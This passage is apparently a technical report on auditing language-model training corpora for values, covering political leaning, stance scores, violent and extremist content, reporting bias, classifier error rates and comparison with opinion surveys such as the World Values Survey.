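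The mix of topics in a corpus also affects which values appear in it. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to rank the values behind their answers to realistic questions. Respondents gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but far less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). A corpus with a lot of legal text could therefore look more conformist than another corpus by the same writers, so comparing corpora topic by topic is safer.

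A text's conclusion may not reveal its values either. Two of the participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the one from Singapore stressed accuracy, while the one from China stressed public safety and social order. A classifier given only their conclusions could not distinguish their values.

### Preference data without a taxonomy

An auditor of preference data usually wants to know why annotators chose one answer over another, and values are only one possible reason. Yao and colleagues took conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, and used a language model to classify the reasons people gave. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. The share mentioning values was 10.4% even among the quarter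 of pairs whose values differed most.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the categories in the data instead of starting with a list:

1. Convert both answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with a few features out of 32. On average, four are active for each pair.
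3. Ask a language model to describe each feature in words, based on pairs where it is strong. A second model applies the description to other pairs, and the researchers discard any feature whose description doesn't fit.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after accounting for length.

The features alone show what a dataset can measure, before anyone looks at the annotators' choices. In PRISM, the answers differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with subjects such as abortion at all. In Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment, they differed more in content, for example in whether they discussed social justice. The last step shows what annotators favoured:

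| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Withholds opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| LMArena, where users vote on models' answers | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

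For HH, this is much more informative than Value Imprint's nearly identical shares for chosen and rejected answers. It also reveals conflicts between the datasets that a developer who combined them might miss. HH's annotators disliked answers that went along with harmful requests, while LMArena's users disliked refusals, often of toxic requests.

The descriptions still need interpretation. The annotators probably rejected answers about sustainability because the answers were irrelevant, not because the annotators were hostile to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had little to do with sustainability, and three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Many other features describe style, such as the use of headings and lists.

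The method also leaves much about the annotators' choices unexplained. On average, the 32 features achieved 67% of the improvement over chance that a model trained directly to predict the choices achieved. On HH the figure was only 30%, so the features did not capture most of what that model had learned about the choices.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, then test whether a language model that follows them can reproduce the annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own on five datasets, using the ten leading principles or features from each dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 helped to predict the choices, compared with 28 of the principles. The principles tended to be broader, and they missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers.

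Both methods need pairs of answers, which pretraining text lacks. Categories found in one dataset are also hard to compare with anything outside it. An auditor comparing a corpus with a population needs categories that exist for both, such as positions on political issues.

### Left and right in the training data

Ceron and colleagues labelled political opinions in the training data of three open models: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (trained on RefinedWeb) and Pythia (trained on the Pile). They chose these models because their corpora don't overlap.

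Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, classified each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Neutral covered non-political and balanced documents. The prompt defined left and right by American party politics, with clues such as "estate tax" for the left and "death tax" for the right. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, it counted as left-leaning or right-leaning accordingly. If one label was left and the other right, the document received Gemma's label.

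| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining (Dolma 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data (DPO) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training datasets contain less political text, but that text leans further left. Left-leaning documents more often discuss minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often discuss taxation, Christianity, gun laws and policing.

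These ratios compare left-leaning documents with right-leaning ones, so they can't show on their own whether the left is overrepresented relative to a population. That would require a comparison with survey respondents. A ratio of 1.77 means that 64% of the documents that take a side lean left. If half of the people who take a side in a population lean left, the left's overrepresentation ratio is 1.28. If 64% of them do, it is 1.

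### Errors in the left-to-right ratio

The researchers tested the combined classifier on American news articles that political experts had labelled, and on documents from Dolma that they had labelled themselves:

| | Left precision | Left recall | Right precision | Right recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 83% | 59% | 80% | 75% |
| Dolma documents | 97% | 81% | 85% | 89% |

In both tests, the classifier misses a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones, so the ratios are probably too low. Multiplying each count by its precision and dividing by its recall raises Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to 2.3 using the error rates for news, or to 2.2 using those for Dolma documents.

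False alarms could have the opposite effect. Neither test shows how often the classifier mistakes an ordinary web page for a political one, because one test contains only news and the other has no neutral documents. If the classifier wrongly labels 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, perhaps because they explain climate science, and none as right-leaning, then Dolma 3's ratio would be about 1.3 before any correction for recall. Reading a few hundred of the flagged documents would show how serious this problem is.

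Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by the news outlets the documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3, and right-leaning ones 0.20%. They call this check classifier-free, but they counted only documents that the classifier had labelled as left- or right-leaning. Their list also has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so a large imbalance was likely from the start.

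### The stance score

A general leaning hides differences between issues, so the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to label whether documents support or oppose eight policies. Two people labelled 200 documents for comparison, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.48 on restrictive financial policy to 0.89 on environmental protection. The model's precision averaged 78% and its recall 84%, but these figures are rough because only 26 to 68 of the documents took a side on each issue.

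If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the stance score is

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

The score runs from −1, when every document that takes a side is opposed, to 1, when every one is in favour. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents support more environmental protection and 217 oppose it, so the score is 622/1,056, or 0.59. For restricting migration, the counts are 234 and 280, and the score is −0.09. Neutral documents don't affect the score, so a policy that few documents discuss can have a score as extreme as a widely discussed one.

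### The correlation with models' opinions

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' own stances using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One statement is that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. They varied the wording of each statement and prompt and collected 2,160 answers per statement. From these answers, they scored each model between −1 and 1 on the same eight policies.

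The scores of models and datasets were strongly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairings. But each correlation is based on only eight points, one for each policy, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98, the interval the paper gives for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and the interval included zero. The seven pairings are also not independent, because five of them involve versions of Olmo 3.

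A high correlation is also easy to get with these policies. Four of them, such as expanding the welfare state, are left-wing, and the other four, such as restricting migration, are right-wing, so a model and a corpus that both lean left will tend to score higher on the first four. If a model took the left-wing side on every issue with equal strength, scoring 1 on four policies and −1 on the rest, its correlation with RefinedWeb would be 0.91 using the paper's counts, slightly higher than Falcon 2's. The result shows that models and corpora lean the same way, but it gives little evidence about whether a model's views match its corpus issue by issue.

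A correlation between a model's stances and those in its corpus also doesn't show that the model got its stances from that corpus. The four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon 2's stances would probably also correlate well with those in Dolma 3, which it never trained on. Controlled training experiments, in which only the data changes, are a better way to find out what the corpus contributes.

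## Measuring how much of a corpus is violent

A count of violent text partly measures what people find worth writing about. If murder is far more common in a corpus than in the world, that reveals little about whether the writers approve of it. An auditor has to allow for this difference, then separate the texts that promote violence from those that report or depict it.

### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) looked up ordinary words in Google's phrase counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "blinked" 390,692 times, although people blink thousands of times a day and very few ever murder anyone. "Breathed" and "hugged" are also much rarer than "murdered". "Was late" appears 15 times as often as "was on time".

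Accidents show the same pattern. In 2006, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often. That is about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and 2.7 per motorcycle crash. These rates are rough, since the text also covers crashes in other years and countries.

Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for the bias in what writers report. Writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that a man has two. They also write about what interests people. A report on a forest fire will include the homes destroyed and the people killed, but probably not the chipmunks killed. The bias also varies by genre, because sports reporters and crime reporters leave out different things.

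Training doesn't necessarily correct reporting bias. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that the models of the time were better than raw counts at judging the plausibility of common but rarely mentioned events, but overestimated very rare events even more than their training text did.

### Homicide in the news

News is a large part of many corpora, and it is one of the few kinds of text that researchers have compared with records of real events. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with the number of articles about each. The shares below are Our World in Data's, except that the share of deaths for terrorism comes from its count of 16 deaths. The last column divides coverage by deaths, which gives the overrepresentation ratio:

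| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of *New York Times* coverage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29.5% | 2.8% | 0.1 |
| Cancer | 26.6% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Suicide | 2.1% | 3.8% | 1.8 |
| Homicide | 0.97% | 41.9% | 43 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | 18.2% | 26,000 |

For homicide, the ratio is 47 in the *Washington Post*, 54 on the Fox News website and 45 across more than 200 American news sources, so an outlet's political leaning makes little difference. The article gives a ratio of about 18,000 for terrorism, because the calculation rounded the share of deaths up to 0.001%. The ratio is very sensitive to details like rounding when an event is this rare.

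The figure of 43 for homicide is also less exact than it looks. Acisu's (2025) methods note, which has the same title as the article, lists search terms for homicide that include "assault", "shooting", "domestic violence" and "execution", and nothing limits the articles to events in the United States. The ratio therefore compares coverage of violence in general, including wars abroad, with American homicide deaths alone. A count of all violent crimes would give a much lower ratio.

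The 41.9%, about 6,500 articles, is a share of the coverage of these 15 causes, not of all news. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (Casolino, 2020) puts the newspaper's output at about 130,000 articles in 2016. If it published a similar number in 2023, about 5% of them matched the search terms for homicide.

Reporting bias also depends on where and when people wrote. Casolino searched 42 million records from the *New York Times* and three Italian newspapers for words such as "killed". Foreign events with few deaths received less coverage the further away they were. Casolino also estimates that wartime and Fascist censorship led Italian papers to leave out about 75% of domestic deaths and suicides, so a corpus of those papers would make the period look unusually peaceful.

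The Italian newspapers also reported the deaths of single women about a third as often as those of single men. Casolino calls this gender bias, but men are more likely than women to die violently, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in deaths. Measuring that part would require comparing the reports with death records.

### Reported, depicted and promoted violence

A text can mention violence without endorsing it. A newspaper report of a stabbing, a crime novel and a post urging people to stab their neighbours all contain violence, but only the post clearly recommends it.

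These differences matter more for an audit of values than the total amount of violence does. A corpus could contain a lot of war reporting but almost nothing in favour of war, or it could contain little violence, most of it portrayed as admirable.

Promotion is also hard to define. A newspaper column in favour of bombing another country promotes violence in the plain sense of the word, and so does an argument for the death penalty. Most tools that researchers have built detect threats, hatred and terrorism, so they would probably miss both. An auditor has to decide whether wars, executions and self-defence count, and check that the classifier's labels match that decision.

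### Early audits of Common Crawl

One of the first attempts to measure harmful text in Common Crawl shows how much the answer depends on the tool. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took a random 1% of the files in a late 2020 crawl, which gave them 5.8 million English pages, and looked for hate speech with three detectors:

- DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24% of the pages.
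- HateSonar, an older kind of classifier trained on tweets and forum posts, flagged 4.02%.
- A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%, counting only pages with at least three matches.

The three detectors often flagged different pages, so their similar figures do little to support one another. The word list mostly found racial slurs, HateSonar also picked up debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's figure also depends on an arbitrary threshold. It would have been 17.78% with a threshold of one match and 1.16% with ten.

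Luccioni and Viviano then tested a common quality filter, which scores each page by how predictable its text is to a model trained on good writing such as Wikipedia. They sorted the pages into thirds by score. The best third had far less sexual material than the worst (0.42% of pages against 3.11%) but about as much hate speech (DELIMIT flagged 5.77% against 5.66%). Hateful text can be fluent and well edited, so filtering for fluency doesn't replace filtering for what the text argues.

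### Safe, topical and toxic pages

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, separated promoting a harm from discussing it, which none of these detectors did. It gave each page one of three labels. A safe page is unrelated to the harm. A topical page, such as a history of riots or a news report on an extremist group, discusses the harm without promoting it. A toxic page promotes the harm, for example by endorsing terrorism or encouraging hatred of an ethnic group.

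The labels apply separately to five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as health misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. GPT-4o, given a long prompt describing the scheme, labelled a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

| Kind of harm | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Toxic, FineWeb | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 | Topical, FineWeb |
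|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ideological | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Illegal | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Pages that discuss hate and violence outnumber pages that promote them by six to one in Common Crawl and by nearly twelve to one in FineWeb. The share of toxic pages is far below the 4% to 6% that Luccioni and Viviano's detectors flagged, although the two studies used different crawls and definitions.

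Filtered corpora contain more text about violence than the raw web does. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to the pages that filters remove. They sorted pages by subject and found that Common Crawl has a larger share of shopping sites, while C4 and FineWeb have larger shares of news, health and law. Quality filters discard shopping pages because those pages are mostly product names and prices, and keep news because it is well-written prose.

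A filter can raise the share of pages that discuss violence without adding any. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages, 12 of which discuss violence. If a filter keeps those 12 and removes 657 others, 343 pages remain and the share rises from 1.2% to 3.5%. The rest of the table fits this explanation. Between Common Crawl and FineWeb, the topical share for every kind of harm rises by a factor of about three or four, so the filters seem to keep more of the kinds of page that discuss serious subjects in general, not violence in particular.

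Nearly all of the difference between FineWeb and Common Crawl is in topical pages, which discuss violence, so adding the topical and toxic shares (3.8% against 1.4%) would misleadingly suggest that FineWeb is 2.7 times as violent. The published share of toxic pages rises from 0.2% in Common Crawl to 0.3% in FineWeb, but these figures are rounded, so the actual change could be anything from none to a doubling.

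C4's word list seems to have worked on sexual material, where the toxic share is 0.5%, compared with 2.2% in Common Crawl. It shows no similar benefit for hate and violence, perhaps because people can promote violence without using any listed word.

### Why the test set's error rate can't hold in the corpus

These shares are only as good as the labels. Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labelled, of which 43 promoted hate or violence. The prompt's precision on those was 0.73 and its recall 0.61. It therefore found about 26 of the 43 pages and wrongly flagged about 10 others:

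| | Toxic for hate and violence | Not toxic for hate and violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 438 | 455 |
| Total | 43 | 448 | 491 |

The false-positive rate is 10/448, or about 2.2%. If this rate held for the million pages from FineWeb, the prompt would have flagged about 22,000 of them even if none were toxic, but it flagged only about 3,000. The usual correction for classifier error would put the true share of toxic pages at about −3%, which is impossible.

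This is because the test set has a much larger share of difficult pages than the web does. The researchers started with a million random pages, used another prompt to select about 50,000 that might involve one of the harms, and took most of the test pages from those.

Using a separate error rate for topical pages doesn't solve the problem. The prompt's typical mistake was to flag pages that merely report a hateful or violent incident. The test set has 59 topical pages on hate and violence, so if all 10 false alarms were among them, the rate for such pages would be 17%. Topical pages make up 3.5% of FineWeb, so at that rate false alarms alone would be 0.6% of all pages, twice the share that the prompt flagged. Either the topical pages in the test set are harder to classify than those in the corpus, or some of the mistakes were of another kind.

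The true share of toxic pages in FineWeb is therefore quite uncertain. It is about 0.5% if every flagged page really is toxic and the prompt found 61% of all toxic pages, but it could be well below 0.3% if most of the flagged pages are news reports.

The choice of model also matters. Mendu and colleagues gave the same prompt to other models and measured what share of toxic pages of any kind each one found. GPT-4o found 79%, Gemini 2 Flash 55% and a small version of DeepSeek's R1 only 3%. The researchers had refined the prompt using GPT-4o, partly to improve its score on this test set, so the comparison favours GPT-4o and its 79% is probably somewhat too high.

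They also trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, to reproduce the prompt's labels with less computation. Its F1 score was 0.91 on sexual content but only 0.51 on hate and violence, the lowest of the five categories. Distinguishing a report of a massacre from praise for it requires knowing the writer's attitude, which is seldom necessary for identifying pornography.

### Extremist text in Dolma

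A study from August 2026 had a human expert read some of the flagged text. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, drew a random sample of 200,000 documents from the original version of Dolma and searched it for extremist speech under three definitions:

- **The UK government's.** Extremism promotes an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy, or make it easier for others to do so.
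- **J. M. Berger's.** Extremists believe that their own group can't succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Hostile action can be anything from verbal attacks to genocide.
- **Alex Schmid's.** Extremists reject democracy and pluralism, prefer force to persuasion, and think that the ends justify the means.

Four language models searched the sample under each definition, then under a combined prompt that asked whether a document met any of the three. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, then rechecked every flagged document with the combined prompt. The number it confirmed is in brackets:

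| | Berger | Schmid | UK | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

The choice of model affected the results at least as much as the definition. Llama flagged three times as many documents as Gemma under the UK definition. It also flagged more under Berger's definition alone than under all three together, which should not happen if it was following the instructions. The two models' confirmed counts are much closer, but this is weak evidence that the counts are right, because the same model confirmed both sets.

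Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 texts that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition:

| What the text contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Extremist narratives | 10 |
| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 6 |
| News about extremism or terrorism | 4 |
| Highly partisan or violent material that is not extremist | 4 |
| Foreign politics that she could not judge without more context | 4 |
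| An attempt to make extreme ideas seem mainstream | 1 |
| Nothing extremist or otherwise problematic | 1 |

Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing and one was left-wing. Two explicitly called for violence. Two models had labelled every text extremist, but the expert judged only a third of them to be. Four of the others were news reports, which Mendu and colleagues' prompt also wrongly flagged. The UK definition did best, with five extremist texts out of ten, but with so few texts this could easily be luck.

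None of the 30 texts was jihadist propaganda. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest this may be because platforms work harder to remove it. A sample of 30 is too small to establish this explanation, since finding none is compatible with a true share of up to about 10% of the flagged texts.

They use the sample to estimate how many documents in Dolma contain extremism or hate speech. About half of the confirmed documents do, so the sample of 200,000 has about 100 such documents, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents outside its code, so the same rate implies 2.5 million. Allowing for a tenfold overcount, they conclude that Dolma contains hundreds of thousands.

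This holds up. Mattheis, the expert and the only person to read the texts, judged 16 of 30 to be extremist or hateful, a share with a 95% interval of 36% to 70%. That implies between 78 and 152 such documents among the 217 that Gemma flagged under the combined prompt. The allowance for a factor of ten is far larger than this uncertainty and would also cover a good deal of disagreement with Mattheis. The true number could be much higher, because nobody checked the documents that the models rejected.

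Explicit calls for violence are rarer. Two texts out of 30 would correspond to about 14 documents in the sample, or 0.007%, with an interval from roughly 4 to 46. In a corpus of 5 billion documents, that range would still be roughly 100,000 to a little over a million documents.

Blocking known extremist websites would remove few of the extremist and hateful texts. Each came from a different site, many of them message boards or comment sections, and most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one document to the whole sample. One text came from an archive of leaked chats. Journalists had published the archive to expose extremist groups, but a model trained on the chats alone would learn only from the extremists' words.

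### Violence in fiction

Mendu and colleagues' scheme has no obvious place for violent fiction. In *Hansel and Gretel*, a girl burns a witch to death by pushing her into an oven. The tale isn't neutral documentation of violence, since the reader is supposed to be glad that the witch is dead, but it doesn't endorse terrorism either.

In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) used labels that writers gave their own stories. They collected 7,866,512 works from Archive of Our Own, a website for fan fiction, which is amateur stories about characters from existing books, films and games. Writers there can attach a warning for graphic depictions of violence, and 571,525 of the works, or 7.3%, had one. The true share is unknown because writers may choose not to use the warnings.

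They then trained classifiers to predict the warning from the text. To make the task manageable, they selected works whose other tags marked them as clearly violent or clearly nonviolent. F1 scores ranged from 0.585 to 0.798. A simple model based on which words and word pairs appear in a story did at least as well as the neural network BERT, because BERT could process only the first 512 tokens and half of the stories had more than about 2,000. An auditor who labels only the opening of each document would similarly miss violence that occurs later.

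The best classifier's precision fell from 77% when 40% of the works were violent to 62% when 20% were. At the site's actual rate of 7.3%, the same error rates would give a precision of about a third. The true precision could be lower, because the test left out the site's many borderline stories.

The warning also shows only that a story depicts violence, not whether the author wants readers to admire the killer or pity the victim. An auditor interested in values would need to label who commits the violence, what happens to them, and how the narrator judges it, and nobody has done this for a large corpus.

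### Threats on social media

For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) had three people label each of 30,000 posts from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with the American right; incels.is, a forum for men who resent their lack of relationships with women; and political forums on Reddit, which bans violent content. A post counted as violent if at least two of the three people labelled it violent.

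| | Posts | Violent | Share | Violent posts that were political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | 10,093 | 158 | 1.56% | 102 |
| incels.is | 9,936 | 73 | 0.73% | 2 |
| Reddit | 9,973 | 12 | 0.12% | 12 |

Even on platforms known for violent language, more than 98% of posts contained no threat. This is partly because the definition of a threat is narrow. A post that reports a shooting doesn't count. Neither does one that urges a government to invade another country, because an ordinary user has no power to order an invasion. This definition suits a moderator who has to find dangerous people, but it excludes some of the plainest endorsements of violence that an audit of values should count.

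The labels are also less certain than the table suggests. The three people disagreed about 676 posts, nearly three times as many as they finally classed as violent. Many of the disagreements were about hypothetical threats, jokes and metaphors. If one vote had been enough to class a post as violent, at least 2.3% of the posts would have been, instead of 0.8%.

An older collection of YouTube comments has a much higher rate, 4.8%, but it can't be compared directly with these figures. The rate is per sentence rather than per post and also includes sympathy with violence, and the comments came from only 19 videos on controversial religious and political subjects.

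Threats are thirteen times as common on Parler as on Reddit, so the choice of forums can affect a corpus's share of threats more than the forums' total size does. Replacing a tenth of the Reddit posts with Parler posts would more than double that share, from 0.12% to about 0.26%.

### What share would be right

The correct share of violent text depends on which kind of reference the auditor has chosen, and each kind applies to different texts.

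If the reference is a population's views, only texts that take a side are relevant. Suppose 10% of adults think political violence is sometimes justified. A matching corpus would have nine texts against it for every one in favour. If 0.3% of pages promote violence, as GPT-4o's labels suggest for FineWeb, then 2.7% would have to condemn it. We can't tell from the published figures whether FineWeb has this ratio, because the 3.5% of pages labelled topical include both condemnation and neutral reporting.

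Luccioni and Viviano doubt that a model should learn from a raw crawl, even if the crawl gave an accurate picture of society, including its hatred. They also point out that the picture is distorted, partly because anonymity encourages some people to be crueller online than in person.

Almost any corpus contains too much violence if the standard is how often violent events occur. Interpersonal violence, including battle, causes under 1% of deaths worldwide, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. The *New York Times* would have had to publish only about 90 of its 6,500 articles on homicide to reduce the subject to its share of American deaths without changing its other coverage. Our World in Data does not recommend this. A developer could instead teach a model how common murder is by including crime statistics. Event frequencies also don't determine how much text promoting violence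 a corpus should contain.

If the reference is a chosen moral standard, the target for text that promotes violence is usually zero or close to it, and there is no limit on text that reports violence. Even then, a developer may want to keep some extremist text so that the model can recognise it. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove such text as thoroughly as possible or keep it with an explanation of what it is.

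### Keeping accounts that condemn violence

The strictest policy, removing everything about violence, would do far more harm than good. GPT-4o labelled 92% of the FineWeb pages about hate and violence as discussing these subjects without promoting them. These pages include histories of massacres, court reports and advice on opposing extremism. Many of them explain why the violence was wrong, which a developer presumably wants the model to learn.

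Crude filters can also raise the toxic share of the violent text that remains. Writers who condemn violence tend to name it openly, while those who promote it often use coded language to avoid moderators. Suppose a keyword filter removes 90% of the topical pages in FineWeb but only half of the toxic ones. The corpus would contain less violence, but the toxic share of its violent text would rise from 8% to 30%.

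One argument against keeping everything is that building the corpus may separate a quotation from the criticism around it, such as when a report quotes a killer's manifesto at length. Nikolaev and Mattheis found conversations in which several people's posts ran together as if one person had written them, so a reader could no longer tell who was objecting to whom. The argument for keeping condemnation holds only if the condemnation stays attached to what it condemns. An auditor can check this by reading the documents as the model receives them. Finding out whether a model trained on them learns to condemn violence requires training experiments.

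## Testing the opinions in a corpus against a survey

A corpus with more left-leaning than right-leaning documents may still match its target population, if that population also leans left. To check, an auditor needs to know what the population thinks, usually from a survey. Documents aren't survey answers, so the auditor has to convert one into something like the other before measuring how far the corpus differs from the population.

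### Three surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) has studied people's beliefs since 1981. The seventh wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 people in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Interviewers normally visit people at home. According to WVS Indonesia, the rules require a representative sample of adults that covers at least 95% of the country's population. In one set of questions, people rate how justifiable 19 acts are, from divorce to political violence, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

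The survey leaves out well over half of the world's countries, and national teams may skip regions with very few people. They translate the questionnaire only into languages that at least 15% of the population speak as a first language, so speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second one. New waves come every five to ten years, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), so the answers may be older than the text in the corpus. Sample sizes are also far from proportional to population. The seventh wave has 3,036 respondents from China and 1,200 from Czechia, so a person in Czechia was about 50 times as likely to be interviewed as a person in China. An auditor who pooled the answers without adjusting for this would not get the world's average opinion.

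The usual reference survey for the United States is Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a group of adults who regularly answer Pew's questions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 of the panel's polls into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with answers from 60 demographic groups.

Pew recruits the panel by writing to random addresses from a postal list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), the target population excludes people in institutions, and the August 2026 survey was available only in English and Spanish. Of the panel members Pew invited, 92% took part. But most people decline to join the panel and many who join drop out, so the response rate over all stages was 3%. Pew adjusts for differences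 in age, education, religion, party and past votes, among other things, but it can't adjust for any other differences between the people who responded and the other 97%.

The third survey is about the US Supreme Court. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022), in *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, asked Americans how they would decide the issues in 32 prominent cases. They surveyed 1,500 people in 2010, 2,000 in 2020 and 2,158 in 2021. The polling company YouGov drew the respondents from its volunteer online panel and matched them to a random sample of adults on characteristics such as age and education. The questions were about policy, such as whether employers may fire someone for being gay, and not about legal reasoning. They covered only issues that reached the Court in a prominent case in those years. Later researchers named this dataset SCOPE. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2026), in *Is the Supreme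 Court veering rightward?*, added a wave every year to 2025, which would suit a newer corpus better.

### The 2026 critique of survey questions

Researchers often put survey questions to language models and compare the answers with people's. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested how much the result depends on the method, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey and four small models. When Libovický sampled many answers from one of the models, Mistral, it seemed about as close to Americans as other Western populations are, with a mean squared difference of 0.022 on answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When Mistral always produced its most probable next word, the difference was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germans and Iranians, the least similar pair of populations.

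This part of the critique applies to a corpus only when a language model labels the documents, since a different prompt could produce different labels. Santurkar and colleagues add that a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it writes in open conversation. A corpus has the reverse problem, because its text is already open-ended and someone has to fit it to the survey's options.

Libovický's other criticism, which applies fully here, is that most comparisons treat each question separately, even though people's opinions on different questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlations between all pairs of answers, for people and for models, and measured how far apart the two sets were. The distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between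 human populations, but 1.62 between Americans and Mistral with the settings that had made it look so similar to them.

A corpus could match the public on every survey question even if its writers combine opinions in ways that few people do. An auditor can rarely check this, because most documents discuss one issue and don't identify the writer. Forums where the same accounts post about many subjects are an exception.

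A survey includes answers from people who have never thought about the subject, whereas a corpus contains only what people chose to write. If opponents of a policy are twice as likely as supporters to write about it, an evenly divided public will produce a corpus that is two-thirds opposed. People may also give an interviewer the respectable answer and write something else online. The crawl and the filters are therefore not necessarily the cause of a gap between a corpus and a survey. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that these surveys were not designed for testing language models, and they were not designed for testing corpora either.

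### Four ways to measure the gap

Suppose that a corpus gives answer $i$ a share $p_i$ and the public gives it a share $q_i$. The simplest measure of the gap is total variation:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If 70% of the documents that take a side support the death penalty and 50% of the public does, total variation is 0.2, meaning that 20% of those documents would have to change sides to match the public.

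Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

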